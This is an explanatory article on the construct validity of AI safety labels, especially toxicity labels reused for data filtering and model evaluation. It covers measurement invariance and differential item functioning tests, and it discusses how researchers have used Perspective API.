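# Construct validity when safety labels are reused across tasks, populations and settings

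## What a safety label measures, and what its reuse assumes

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score or label as a measure of some property, for a stated use. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. It also applies to safety labels, which are judgements that a text is toxic, that a request is harmful or that one answer is better than another. AI developers use these labels to train models, filter training data and grade output, and they often take a label made for one of these purposes and use it for another.

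Suppose someone posts "Only an idiot would vote for this budget" on a newspaper's forum. The newspaper's moderators want to know which comments drive readers away, so they define a toxic comment as a rude or disrespectful one that is likely to make people leave the discussion. Perspective API, a widely used service for scoring comments, works with a similar definition. Four of the moderators' five annotators label the comment toxic, and the newspaper archives it with that label. Some years later, a company trains a classifier on this label and many thousands like it. The company uses the classifier to remove high-scoring web pages from a language model's training data. It then runs the same classifier over the finished model's answers and publishes the average score as the model's toxicity. Each step in this invented case is common practice.

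The moderators needed a label to identify comments that make forum readers leave. The company needs one to identify pages that would teach a model bad behaviour, and later one to identify answers that would hurt or offend their readers. The forum is the source setting, for which the label was made and checked, and the web pages and the model's answers are target settings. The label's validity transfers if the evidence for its meaning on the forum also holds for the pages and the answers. The company has assumed that it does. The assumption may well be true, but nothing the newspaper did could have established it.

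### From a broad concept to a label

Toxicity is a construct, a property that people have to infer because they cannot observe it. Cronbach and Meehl's classic 1955 paper, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". With safety labels, the attribute belongs to a text, a request or a model. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat the toxicity of online comments as an unobserved target construct, and annotations as error-prone proxies that a classifier learns to predict.

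The instrument is everything that produces the label: the definition, instructions, annotators or classifier, response scale and threshold. Raising the threshold from three votes in five to four changes the instrument, even if every annotator gives the same answers as before.

Researchers make several decisions in getting from a construct to an instrument. The political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divided this process into four levels. The first is the background concept, the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word such as "democracy". Researchers choose among these meanings and write an explicit definition, called the systematized concept. They use the definition to develop indicators, which are procedures for scoring cases, and then apply the indicators to get scores.

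Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the scheme to generative AI and worked through the example of text that demeans social groups. The evaluator first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then a definition. To connect the definition to something observable, the evaluator lists linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and decides to count how many times they occur. These steps are all theoretical. Before anyone labels a system's output, the evaluator still has to build the instrument by choosing between sociolinguists, members of the groups and crowdworkers as annotators, writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples, running pilots and deciding how to add up the counts.

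It helps to keep the stages apart because people can disagree about either one. Adcock and Collier imagine a researcher who doubts that Mexico before 2000 deserved 5 out of 10 on an index of democracy. The researcher may think that the score doesn't fit the index's own definition of democracy, or that the definition itself is poor. Adcock and Collier count only the first doubt as a matter of measurement validity, while Wallach and colleagues apply the same set of checks to both. The wider view is more helpful for reuse, because a label can follow its definition faithfully even when that definition is useless for the new purpose. In an extreme example from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", a definition that is precise and easy to apply but has nothing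 to do with safety.

In machine learning, the middle stage is often missing. Wallach and colleagues point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. The developers of both tests went almost directly from a loose definition of a stereotype to a task for crowdworkers. The workers had to decide whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and they could reach different answers. Anyone reusing such labels has no written definition of the construct to compare with their own.

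### Four accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that tie it to observations and to other constructs. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from this network and checking whether they come true. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test said to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The palm-sweat correlation alone would also fit a test of academic ambition, but negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims make that interpretation unlikely.

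On this account, constructs make reuse possible. A counsellor who must predict behaviour in a situation that nobody has studied has to rely on what is known about anxiety in general. Physicists apply the same concept of temperature to the sun and to a gas in a room, though they measure the two by entirely different operations, because one theory connects them. But the evidence convinces only those who accept the network. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same findings can discredit a test for the first and validate it for the second. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that a user who rejects the test author's theory has to validate the test again. The company in the forum example is in this position if it uses "toxic" to mean "harmful to learn from".

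In a 1989 chapter that shaped the field's later standards, the psychologist Samuel Messick treated validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) summarises the tradition that followed, in which construct validity became the single overarching concern, with content, criteria and consequences all contributing to it. On this view, a toxicity dataset is valid only for a particular interpretation and use, as in the claim "this label, read as a sign of that property, is a sound basis for this decision". Interpreting the label differently or using it for another decision makes a new claim, which needs its own evidence.

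Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), turned this into a procedure. The user sets out the chain of inferences that leads from an observation to a decision and then checks each link, with more ambitious claims needing more support. For the forum comment the chain might run as follows:

1. Scoring: the ticks of five annotators justify the label "toxic".
2. Generalisation: another five annotators from the same pool would have produced the same label.
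3. Extrapolation: what annotators mark as toxic is what makes real readers leave.
4. Decision: moderators should therefore hide the comment.

When the company filters web pages, it has to replace the third link with a claim about what models learn from such pages, and the fourth with a rule for deleting them. The first two links may still hold for the original comments, but filtering web pages adds a classifier and a different kind of text to the chain. With Kane's approach, a user can identify which part of the old evidence to keep.

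The psychologists Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden rejected this whole development. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This definition does not depend on how the test is used. In an earlier paper, *Validity and Truth*, they had argued that validity belongs to the test itself, and that validation is how we check validity, just as verification is how we check truth. They also objected to equating measurement with correlation, because then "everything measures everything else to a certain extent" and every test would be valid.

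On Borsboom's account, a new purpose requires no new evidence of validity. Whether the company should delete toxic pages is a serious policy question. But the attribute must exist in the new material and still produce the label there. Suppose annotators ticked the box because they noticed contempt for another reader, whereas the classifier reacts mainly to the word "idiot". On the forum, contempt and the word may occur together so often that nobody notices the difference. On a page of dialogue from a novel, the classifier's score no longer depends on contempt, so it measures something else. Finding this out requires studying how the classifier produces its score, for instance by swapping single words and checking whether the score changes. A correlation between toxicity scores and some other score would not be enough.

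The requirement that the attribute exist is the harder one to meet. If "toxicity" is only a convenient name for several unrelated reactions, then no toxicity label is valid, on the forum or anywhere else. This is less of a problem for the use-based accounts, since a label may support a decision well enough without corresponding to a single thing in the world. The dispute continues, and Borsboom and colleagues themselves concluded in the earlier paper that neither logic nor data requires choosing one theory of measurement over another. In practice, all four accounts require new evidence when the texts or the annotators change along with the purpose, and they differ mainly when only the purpose changes.

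### Kinds of evidence

Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". Most methodologists now treat the common ones as names for kinds of evidence about a single question. The table lists five of them, and several of its examples adapt Wallach and colleagues' case of demeaning text.

| Evidence | What it concerns | Safety example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the label covers the construct, and only the construct | A rulebook for demeaning text lists comparisons with animals but omits slurs |
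| Convergent | Whether the label agrees with sound measures of the same construct | Trained sociolinguists and a separately built classifier pick out the same demeaning answers |
| Discriminant | Whether the label stays apart from measures of other constructs | Toxicity scores stay low for text that is merely gloomy |
| Predictive | Whether the label forecasts something outside itself that the construct should affect | More readers leave a thread after a comment marked toxic |
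| Consequential | What happens when people act on the label | A filter for demeaning text blocks a disabled user who wants help writing about their own life |

Convergent evidence is the easiest kind to collect and to overrate. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, warn that agreement with a measure that has not been properly validated gives a false sense of security. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It counts a new arrest as reoffending, so its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that does the same, and this agreement would hide the difference between being arrested and committing a crime. Two toxicity classifiers trained on the same forum labels would similarly agree because they share those labels, whether or not the labels measure toxicity well.

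Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish predictive evidence from the accuracy that machine learning papers usually report. Accuracy on held-out labels shows how well a classifier reproduces the annotators' judgments. Predictive evidence has to come from outside the labels, and for safety it is scarce. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on the share of outputs that pass or fail. This share ignores how severe each failure is, and Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

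### Why agreement among annotators is not enough

Makers of labelled datasets usually report how often their annotators agreed. Agreement is evidence of reliability, the consistency of a measurement when someone repeats it with other people or on another occasion. Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to precision in statistics and validity to the absence of bias. They write a measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. Otherwise, averaging does not help. For example, both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more, and collecting more profiles would not remove this bias.

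A safety label needs one further term. Let the score that annotator *j* gives to text *i* be

*y*ᵢⱼ = *t*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *t* is the text's real toxicity, *s* is a reaction that all the annotators share but that has nothing to do with toxicity, such as a dislike of swearing, and *e* is individual error. If the three parts vary independently, the correlation between two annotators is

(Var *t* + Var *s*) / (Var *t* + Var *s* + Var *e*).

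Suppose the variances of real toxicity, *s* and *e* are 1, 8 and 1. The annotators' scores then correlate at 0.9, which most dataset papers would report as good agreement, but real toxicity accounts for only a tenth of the variation in the scores. Annotators who looked for the word "hibiscus" would also agree almost perfectly, so high agreement doesn't show that the scores measure toxicity. Hiring more annotators from the same pool averages out *e* but leaves *s* unchanged.

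Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem within tests. They warned that high internal consistency may even lower validity, and cited a reasoning test whose scores depended strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question.

Methodologists disagree about whether low agreement rules out validity. Adcock and Collier report that some think unreliable scores can still be right on average, while others consider reliability necessary for validity. Neither group considers reliability sufficient.

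### What reuse can change

Wallach and colleagues hold that an instrument's validity needs to be re-examined in each new context, and they count the reasons for measuring and the population of texts as part of the context. When safety labels are reused, five things can change.

The concept changes when the company treats a label defined as "likely to make people leave a discussion" as if it meant "harmful". The annotators change when it hires people in another country, or uses a language model, to label more texts for the dataset. After such a change, psychometricians ask whether measurement invariance holds, meaning that texts with the same level of the construct have the same chance of each label whoever assigns it.

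The date can matter even if the instrument stays the same, because the construct itself may change. Adcock and Collier note that nineteenth-century regimes that historians treat as early democracies would fail a late twentieth-century standard, which includes universal suffrage. Insults and the norms about them can change in the same way, and much faster.

When the setting changes, different readers encounter the same words for different reasons, as when a sentence from a forum quarrel appears in a novel or a chatbot conversation. The model being judged may also change. Annotators who learned to recognise harmful answers from one generation of models have seen that generation's failures, but a newer model may fail in ways their instructions do not mention.

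The company in the example has changed at least the concept and the setting, and probably the date and the annotators too. If its toxicity figures then look odd, the company cannot tell why from the figures alone. Cronbach and Meehl similarly observed that when two tests that should correlate do not, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, and one cannot tell which from the correlation.

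## Statistical tests of whether a label means the same thing in two groups

Suppose the company in the forum example wants to know whether a gaming site is more toxic than the newspaper's forum. It draws 200 comments from each, and its annotators label 40% of the newspaper comments and 60% of the gaming comments as toxic. The gaming site may be more toxic, but the annotators may also have mistaken the players' banter for hostility, and so applied the label more readily to gaming comments than to equally toxic newspaper comments. If they did, the label does not mean the same thing on the two sites, and the 20-point gap could be an artefact.

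Psychometricians developed methods to distinguish these explanations when two groups of people take the same test. With safety labels, comments take the place of the people, and the questions annotators answer about each comment replace the test questions, or items.

### The definition of invariance

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, used a definition that he credited to Mellenbergh, one of Borsboom's co-authors. A score or label X is invariant if

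F(X | construct, group) = F(X | construct)

where F is the probability distribution of X. In words, once we know a comment's level of the construct, its group tells us nothing more about the label it will get. The newspaper's forum and the gaming site may still differ in how many toxic comments they have.

Meredith used "group" to mean any characteristic by which one might select cases, so the definition also covers dates, settings and pools of annotators. He warned that invariance across one division does not guarantee invariance across a finer one. For example, a test that works the same way for men and women may not do so once the researcher also divides each sex by age.

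Equal average scores are not evidence of invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, describe an example in which language models answered personality questionnaires. Some models tend to pick the same option whatever the question. Because the questionnaires phrase some questions positively and others negatively, these models' average scores fall near the middle of the scale. Human averages also tend to lie there, so the models look human on average even though their answers don't depend on personality.

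### Four levels of invariance

Nobody can observe the construct, so researchers test the definition through a model. The usual choice is the factor model, in which each item's score is

*x* = intercept + loading × construct + error.

Suppose annotators rate every comment from 1 to 7 on how insulting, threatening and contemptuous it is. Each of these three items has its own intercept, which is the expected rating when toxicity is zero, and its own loading, which is the amount the rating rises when toxicity rises by one unit. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) sets out four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

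| Level | What must be equal in both groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure the construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Covariances and regression slopes, such as how fast toxicity rises with the length of a thread |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels, such as which site is more toxic |
| Strict | The error variances as well | Nothing further, according to Leitgöb and colleagues |

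Comparing average ratings between groups requires equal intercepts. Suppose the average toxicity is 2 on both sites and the loading of the insult item is 1. If the intercept is 1.0 for newspaper comments and 1.5 for gaming comments, the average insult ratings are 3.0 and 3.5, a half-point gap even though the sites are equally toxic. Unequal intercepts can also hide a real difference. If gaming comments were less toxic by 0.5, both sites would average 3.0.

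Unequal loadings distort slopes in a similar way. If the loading is 1 on the newspaper's forum and 0.5 on the gaming site, the same real increase in toxicity raises the gaming site's ratings by half as much. The company might wrongly conclude that long threads increase toxicity less on the gaming site.

Methodologists disagree about strict invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies do not test it because it does not directly affect whether averages and slopes are comparable. Wu, Li and Zumbo call it a necessary condition for comparing constructs. Meredith argued that fair selection requires it, because people with the same qualifications have different chances of selection if the test is noisier for one group.

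The disagreement matters for safety labels because many of them are used to filter content. Suppose the company removes every comment with a rating above 4, and consider comments whose expected rating is 3. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the newspaper's forum and 1 on the gaming site, the filter removes about 2% of these comments on the forum and about 16% on the gaming site. Comments of the same kind are therefore removed about seven times as often on the gaming site, even though the intercepts and loadings are equal and a comparison of averages would be sound. Meredith also asserted, without proof, that strict invariance matters for yes/no items. If an annotator says yes whenever an underlying reaction passes a fixed point, the chance of a yes depends on how much that reaction varies.

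### How much misfit to tolerate

Researchers usually test for invariance by fitting a series of factor models to both groups at once. They first let every loading and intercept differ between the groups, then force the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts as well. If a restriction makes the model fit much worse, they reject that level of invariance.

It is hard to decide what counts as a much worse fit. The traditional chi-square test checks whether the restricted model fits worse by more than chance would explain. Jorgensen, Kite and colleagues point out in *Permutation Randomization Methods for Testing Measurement Equivalence and Detecting Differential Item Functioning* that in large samples the test detects negligible misfit. A company with a million labelled comments would reject invariance almost every time.

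Many researchers therefore look at the change in a fit index instead. The most common is the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. Researchers usually accept invariance if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01. They often also limit the rise in two indices of misfit, the RMSEA and the SRMR. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a validation of a dental questionnaire, allowed the RMSEA to rise by up to 0.015, and the SRMR by up to 0.030 when testing for equal loadings and 0.010 when testing for equal intercepts. It also noted that methodologists have not agreed on the best indices or limits.

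These limits have a weak basis. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated data that violated invariance and found that a CFI limit of 0.002 worked well. That is five times stricter than the usual limit, so a fall of 0.005 would pass under the usual limit but fail under theirs. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* argues that no single limit can work everywhere, because the size of the change depends on the model and the data. It proposes simulating data like the researcher's own and deriving limits from them.

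The choice of criterion may affect what researchers report. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, surveyed published tests and found that those reporting fit indices tended to achieve higher levels of invariance. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers seldom test the configural model properly, although every later comparison starts from it. If one factor does not explain the ratings on either site, showing that the restricted model fits almost as well as the configural model is weak evidence that the label means the same thing on both.

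### Partial and approximate invariance

Full invariance rarely holds in survey data, according to Leitgöb and colleagues, so researchers have looked for weaker conditions that still allow comparisons. Under partial invariance, some items may differ between groups as long as others do not. A common recommendation is that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough to compare averages. In the example, the company could let the contempt item have a different intercept for gaming comments and rely on the insult and threat items to make the two sites comparable. Putnick and Bornstein found that researchers reported partial invariance for about a third of tests. A few studies concluded that partial invariance is insufficient, but Leitgöb and colleagues cite more recent simulations in which it performed well under various conditions.

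Approximate invariance allows every item to differ a little between groups. In the Bayesian version, the researcher assumes in advance that these differences scatter around zero with a small variance, such as 0.01, and so expects about 95% of them to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The method works best when many small differences cancel out. When one item differs greatly, the assumption pulls its estimate towards the average and pushes the estimates for items that differ little away from their true values.

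Another method, alignment, suits cases where only one or a few items differ substantially between groups. It looks for the group averages that leave most items nearly invariant and a few clearly different. Choosing between the two methods therefore requires some idea of what went wrong. Alignment is better if annotators misread one question about banter, while the Bayesian method is better if the two sites differ slightly in vocabulary on every question.

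### A model for yes/no labels

The factor model suits ratings on a scale, but most safety labels are a simple yes or no. For these, psychometricians use item response theory (IRT). In its two-parameter model, the probability that a comment gets a "yes" on an item is

P(yes | *θ*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the comment's toxicity. The location *b* is the toxicity at which annotators are equally likely to say yes or no. The discrimination *a* describes how sharply the probability rises around that point, and plays the part of the loading in the factor model. If annotators use the label for slurs and very little else, *b* is high. If they tick it almost at random, *a* is close to zero. A related model, the many-facet Rasch model, adds a severity for each annotator.

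An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if *a* or *b* differs between groups once both groups are on the same scale of toxicity. If only *b* differs, the DIF is uniform. Suppose *a* is 1 on both sites, and *b* is 0 for newspaper comments and −1 for gaming comments. Annotators then label a newspaper comment of toxicity 0 as toxic 50% of the time, and an equally toxic gaming comment 73% of the time. At toxicity 2, they do so 88% and 95% of the time. The difference in log odds is 1 at every level of toxicity, but the difference in probability shrinks from 23 points to 7 because annotators label nearly all very toxic comments as toxic on either site. Uniform DIF therefore affects the labels of borderline comments most.

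If *a* differs, the DIF is non-uniform. Let *b* be 0 on both sites, and let *a* be 2 for newspaper comments but 0.5 for gaming comments, perhaps because the annotators don't understand the game's slang. At toxicity 1, they label 88% of newspaper comments and 62% of gaming comments. At toxicity −1, they label 12% and 38%. A filter based on these labels would delete a larger share of harmless comments and miss a larger share of toxic ones on the gaming site than on the newspaper site, even if it deleted the same share of all comments on both.

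### Matching comments on the other questions

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure detects DIF without fitting an IRT model. The analyst sorts comments by the answers to the other questions on the form and compares the groups among comments with similar answers. Suppose the company's form asks whether a comment is toxic and also asks other questions, such as whether it insults someone, makes a threat or uses a slur. The analyst counts the "yes" answers to these other questions and splits the comments into a low-count and a high-count stratum.

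The table gives two sets of invented results. In both, annotators label 80 of 200 newspaper comments (40%) and 120 of 200 gaming comments (60%) as toxic, the same rates the company saw.

| Result | Stratum | Newspaper: toxic / not | Gaming: toxic / not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 20 / 80 | 40 / 60 |
| A | High | 60 / 40 | 80 / 20 |
| B | Low | 45 / 105 | 15 / 35 |
| B | High | 35 / 15 | 105 / 45 |

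In result B, annotators apply the label to 30% of comments in the low stratum and 70% in the high stratum on both sites. The gaming site has a higher overall rate only because more of its comments fall in the high stratum. There is no sign of DIF, and if the other questions are sound, the gaming site really is more toxic. In result A, the two sites have the same number of comments in each stratum, but annotators apply the label to gaming comments more often in both strata.

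The procedure combines the strata into a common odds ratio. With the newspaper as the reference group and the gaming site as the focal group, it is

Σ (reference toxic × focal not toxic / *N*) ÷ Σ (reference not toxic × focal toxic / *N*)

where *N* is the number of comments in the stratum. For result A, the low stratum contributes 20 × 60 / 200 = 6 to the top and 80 × 40 / 200 = 16 to the bottom. The high stratum contributes 60 × 20 / 200 = 6 and 40 × 80 / 200 = 16. The common odds ratio is therefore 12 / 32 = 0.375, whereas for result B it is 1. A ratio of 0.375 means that the odds of the toxic label are about 2.7 times as high for a gaming comment as for a matched newspaper comment.

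The US Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts this ratio to a scale called delta by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. Result A gives −2.35 × ln 0.375, or about 2.3. ETS counts a delta as large if its absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly above 1. Reviewers would normally examine a test question with a delta this size before it was used again.

The procedure works best for uniform DIF. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, note that it estimates one odds ratio for all strata without modelling how it may vary between them. In the slang example, if each stratum has 100 comments from each site, with the percentages given above, newspaper comments have lower odds of the label in the low stratum and higher odds in the high stratum. The two differences cancel to give a common odds ratio of exactly 1, so the procedure misses both. Logistic regression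 avoids this problem by adding a term that lets the gap between groups change with the matching score.

### The circular choice of anchors

Matching assumes that the other questions work the same way on both sites. To check this, the analyst has to match comments on further questions, which need checking in turn. At some point the analyst must assume that certain questions work the same way on both sites and use them as anchors.

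Wallin and Huang give an example of a biased anchor. Five items have group differences of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale, so the first three are sound. An analyst who picks the fifth item as the anchor assumes its difference is zero. The other differences then become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2, and the estimated average of the second group rises by 0.8. On the company's form, three sound questions would appear biased in favour of gaming comments, and the gaming site would appear more toxic than it is. Both versions of the model predict the same answers, so collecting more comments cannot show which is right.

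This problem does not affect every comparison. The fifth item differs from the first by 0.8 in either version, so the analyst can be confident that at least one of them works differently in the two groups, but can't tell which.

Several methods try to choose anchors from the data. One starts with all the items, removes those that show DIF and repeats the analysis until the set stops changing. Wallin and Huang caution that a stable set may still contain biased items. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, instead choose the version of the model with the smallest sum of absolute DIF effects. When all items discriminate equally, this places zero at the median difference. In the five-item example the median is 0, so the method gives the correct answer. Chen and colleagues prove that with equal discriminations it is enough for more than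 half of the items to be free of DIF. If the differences were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the median would be 0.6, and the method would treat the three biased items as sound and the two sound ones as biased.

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption for educational testing, where a test developer expects to find a few bad questions in a large pool. The assumption is harder to defend for a short annotation form. The same annotator usually answers all the questions about a comment in about a minute, and if they mistake banter for hostility, the mistake will probably affect most of their answers.

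In the extreme case, all the items share the same bias, and an invariance test cannot detect it. If every question on the form is shifted by 0.8 for gaming comments, and all discriminations are 1, the answers look exactly as they would if gaming comments were more toxic by 0.8. To detect the bias, the company needs evidence from outside the form, such as whether players leave after reading these comments. Such shared bias is the main reason a passed invariance test cannot establish that a label is valid. Agreement among annotators has the same limitation, since it also stays high when they all share an irrelevant reaction.

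### Samples and causes

A significance test can miss large DIF when the sample is small. Result A has a Mantel-Haenszel chi-square of 18.0, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With a tenth as many comments in every cell, the odds ratio is still 0.375 and delta is still 2.3, but the chi-square falls to 1.0, so an analyst who looked only at significance would call the label invariant.

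Related samples have the opposite effect and make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 400 comments came from 20 threads of 20 comments each, and labels within a thread correlated at 0.2. A common rough correction divides the chi-square by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8, lowering it to about 3.75, which is below the threshold. The same caution applies when the respondents are language models, as in a DIF audit of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, because many models descend from the same base model.

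Matching can also produce false alarms, because two comments with the same number of "yes" answers need not be equally toxic. If one site is more toxic overall, its comments may still be somewhat more toxic than the other site's comments with the same count. Wallin and Huang explain that the count captures all the information in the answers about the construct only when all items discriminate equally, which is seldom true of real forms.

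Even when DIF is real, the statistics do not show its cause. Meredith suspected that most item bias comes from minor traits that the test's makers did not intend to measure. In the toxicity example, swearing might be such a trait. If players swear more than newspaper readers and annotators dislike swearing, the toxic label will show DIF against gaming comments. But the matching questions may be at fault instead. If toxicity properly includes both hostility and obscenity, and the matching questions cover only hostility, then equally hostile comments from the two sites will differ in obscenity. The toxic label will then show DIF even though annotators apply it the same way on both sites.

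Statistical tests don't identify the cause of DIF. To find it, Wallin and Huang recommend reviewing the item's wording and interviewing respondents about how they understood it. The company could ask annotators why they marked certain gaming comments as toxic. If they mention swearing, it can rewrite the instructions. Dropping the question is riskier, because the remaining ones may no longer cover the construct. The company should also check how the DIF affects any total score, since biases in opposite directions can cancel out and several small ones in the same direction can add up to a large difference.

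### Labels that consist of a single question

All these tests need several items, but a typical safety dataset records only one answer for each text, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Without other questions, the analyst has nothing to match on. Results A and B would then look identical, with 80 of 200 comments labeled toxic on one site and 120 of 200 on the other. Result A contains large DIF and Result B contains none, but the company could not tell which result it had.

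Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, proposes a way to examine single items. His model assumes that each answer reflects an underlying reaction that varies continuously. Respondents choose a category according to where their reaction falls between a series of thresholds. The thresholds are the same for all groups, but each group has its own average reaction *μ* and its own spread *σ*. The probability of answering above a threshold *τ* is

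Φ((*μ* − *τ*) / *σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Padgett treats 1/*σ* as the item's discrimination, since a question separates people less sharply in a group whose reactions vary widely.

The model also includes a penalty for differences between groups, which pulls their estimates together. The analyst varies the strength of the penalty and checks which groups still differ. Padgett suggests flagging a group if its average is more than 0.255 from the overall average, a shift that turns a probability of 50% into 60%, or if its discrimination differs from the baseline by more than 10%. He also recommends checking the confidence intervals.

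Padgett tried the method on a survey question about happiness asked in many countries. Indonesians gave higher answers than the average respondent, and the model flagged the difference as uniform DIF. But Padgett acknowledges that Indonesians may simply be happier. A single item cannot separate a real difference in the construct from a tendency to answer differently. The item also appeared to discriminate less well in India, but a single item cannot separate this from greater real variation in happiness among Indians. Padgett advises against using the method when several items are available.

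Yes/no labels are even harder to test because they give only one proportion per group, whereas a question with several answer categories gives enough proportions to estimate both an average and a spread. If the company fixes the spread at 1 and the threshold at 0, the newspaper's 40% becomes an average of −0.25 and the gaming site's 60% becomes 0.25. These averages restate the original gap on another scale. They would be the same for results A and B, so the company can't use the model to answer its original question.

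The company's options depend on which groups it wants to compare. To check whether two pools of annotators use the label alike, it can have both pools label the same comments. One question per comment is then enough, because the comments' toxicity is identical for both pools and any systematic difference in their labels must come from the annotators or their working conditions. To check whether the label's use has changed over time, it can ask today's annotators to relabel old comments. The newspaper's forum and the gaming site, however, have different original comments. To compare the two sites, the company has to ask further questions about at least a sample of the comments and then defend its choice of anchors.

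## Using a toxicity label to measure a different concept

A label that works identically on both sites can still mislead the company if it wants to measure something other than toxicity, such as hate speech or political incivility. The best-documented case of such reuse is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. It scores short texts between 0 and 1 on each of six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day.

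### Perspective's definition and its annotators' instructions

Jigsaw's definition of toxicity combines a condition about a comment's manner with one about its effect. The comment must be "rude", "disrespectful" or "unreasonable", and it must also be likely to drive people out of the discussion. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that the annotation instructions accepted either condition alone. A rating template in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) similarly describes a very toxic comment as very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, "or otherwise very likely to make a user leave a discussion".

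Suppose that 20 of 100 forum comments are rude, 15 would make readers leave, and 10 meet both criteria. The published definition requires both, so it covers 10 comments, whereas the instructions require either one, so they cover 25. Ten of those 25 are rude but would not make anyone leave, perhaps because they are jokes between friends. A researcher who had read only the definition would be wrong to treat those ten as comments that make people leave.

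Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people away. They cite a field experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations produced larger reply trees. Neither finding refutes the definition, since people may leave one discussion but stay on the platform, and a thread can grow while its calmer participants drop out. But the same comment apparently repels some readers and attracts others, so its effect depends on the reader as well as the text.

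The scores are also easy to misread. Each score is the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, assuming that half of all comments are. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset with that mix. A score of 0.7 does not mean that seven readers in ten would object, or that the comment is more harmful than one scoring 0.5. Researchers who needed a yes/no label had to choose a threshold, and many did not report it.

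### How researchers used the scores

Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases and followed citations to find 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers tested it as a baseline on datasets of toxic or hateful language in 83 papers, and used it to evaluate language models in 61, to measure online discourse in social science in 50, and to filter training data in 29. The other 18 papers critiqued the tool. These counts are approximate, because one author sorted the papers by hand, mostly from extracts, and a language model used as a check assigned the same type of use in only 80% of cases.

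The 83 baseline papers provide little evidence for Perspective's validity. A good result on a benchmark labeled for offensive language shows only that Perspective tracks offensive language. When a benchmark has toxicity labels, they usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data, so a good result shows only that the tool reproduces that scheme.

In the 140 papers on model evaluation, social science and filtering, the findings depend on what the score measures. Some researchers used the toxicity score to study toxic language, as Jigsaw intended. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), for example, scored posts and replies on X from the 2024 US presidential election. Others studied hate speech using a narrower attribute, such as identity attack, as a proxy, and usually acknowledged that the two differ. A third group studied hate speech, political incivility or the safety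 of language models but used the general toxicity score without mentioning any difference. Hartmann and colleagues consider this third practice the most serious problem, though they do not say how many papers follow it.

Hate speech attacks people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, while toxicity covers rudeness in general. Swearing at a referee is toxic but not hateful, while a calm argument that an ethnic group should lose the vote is hateful but may contain no rude words.

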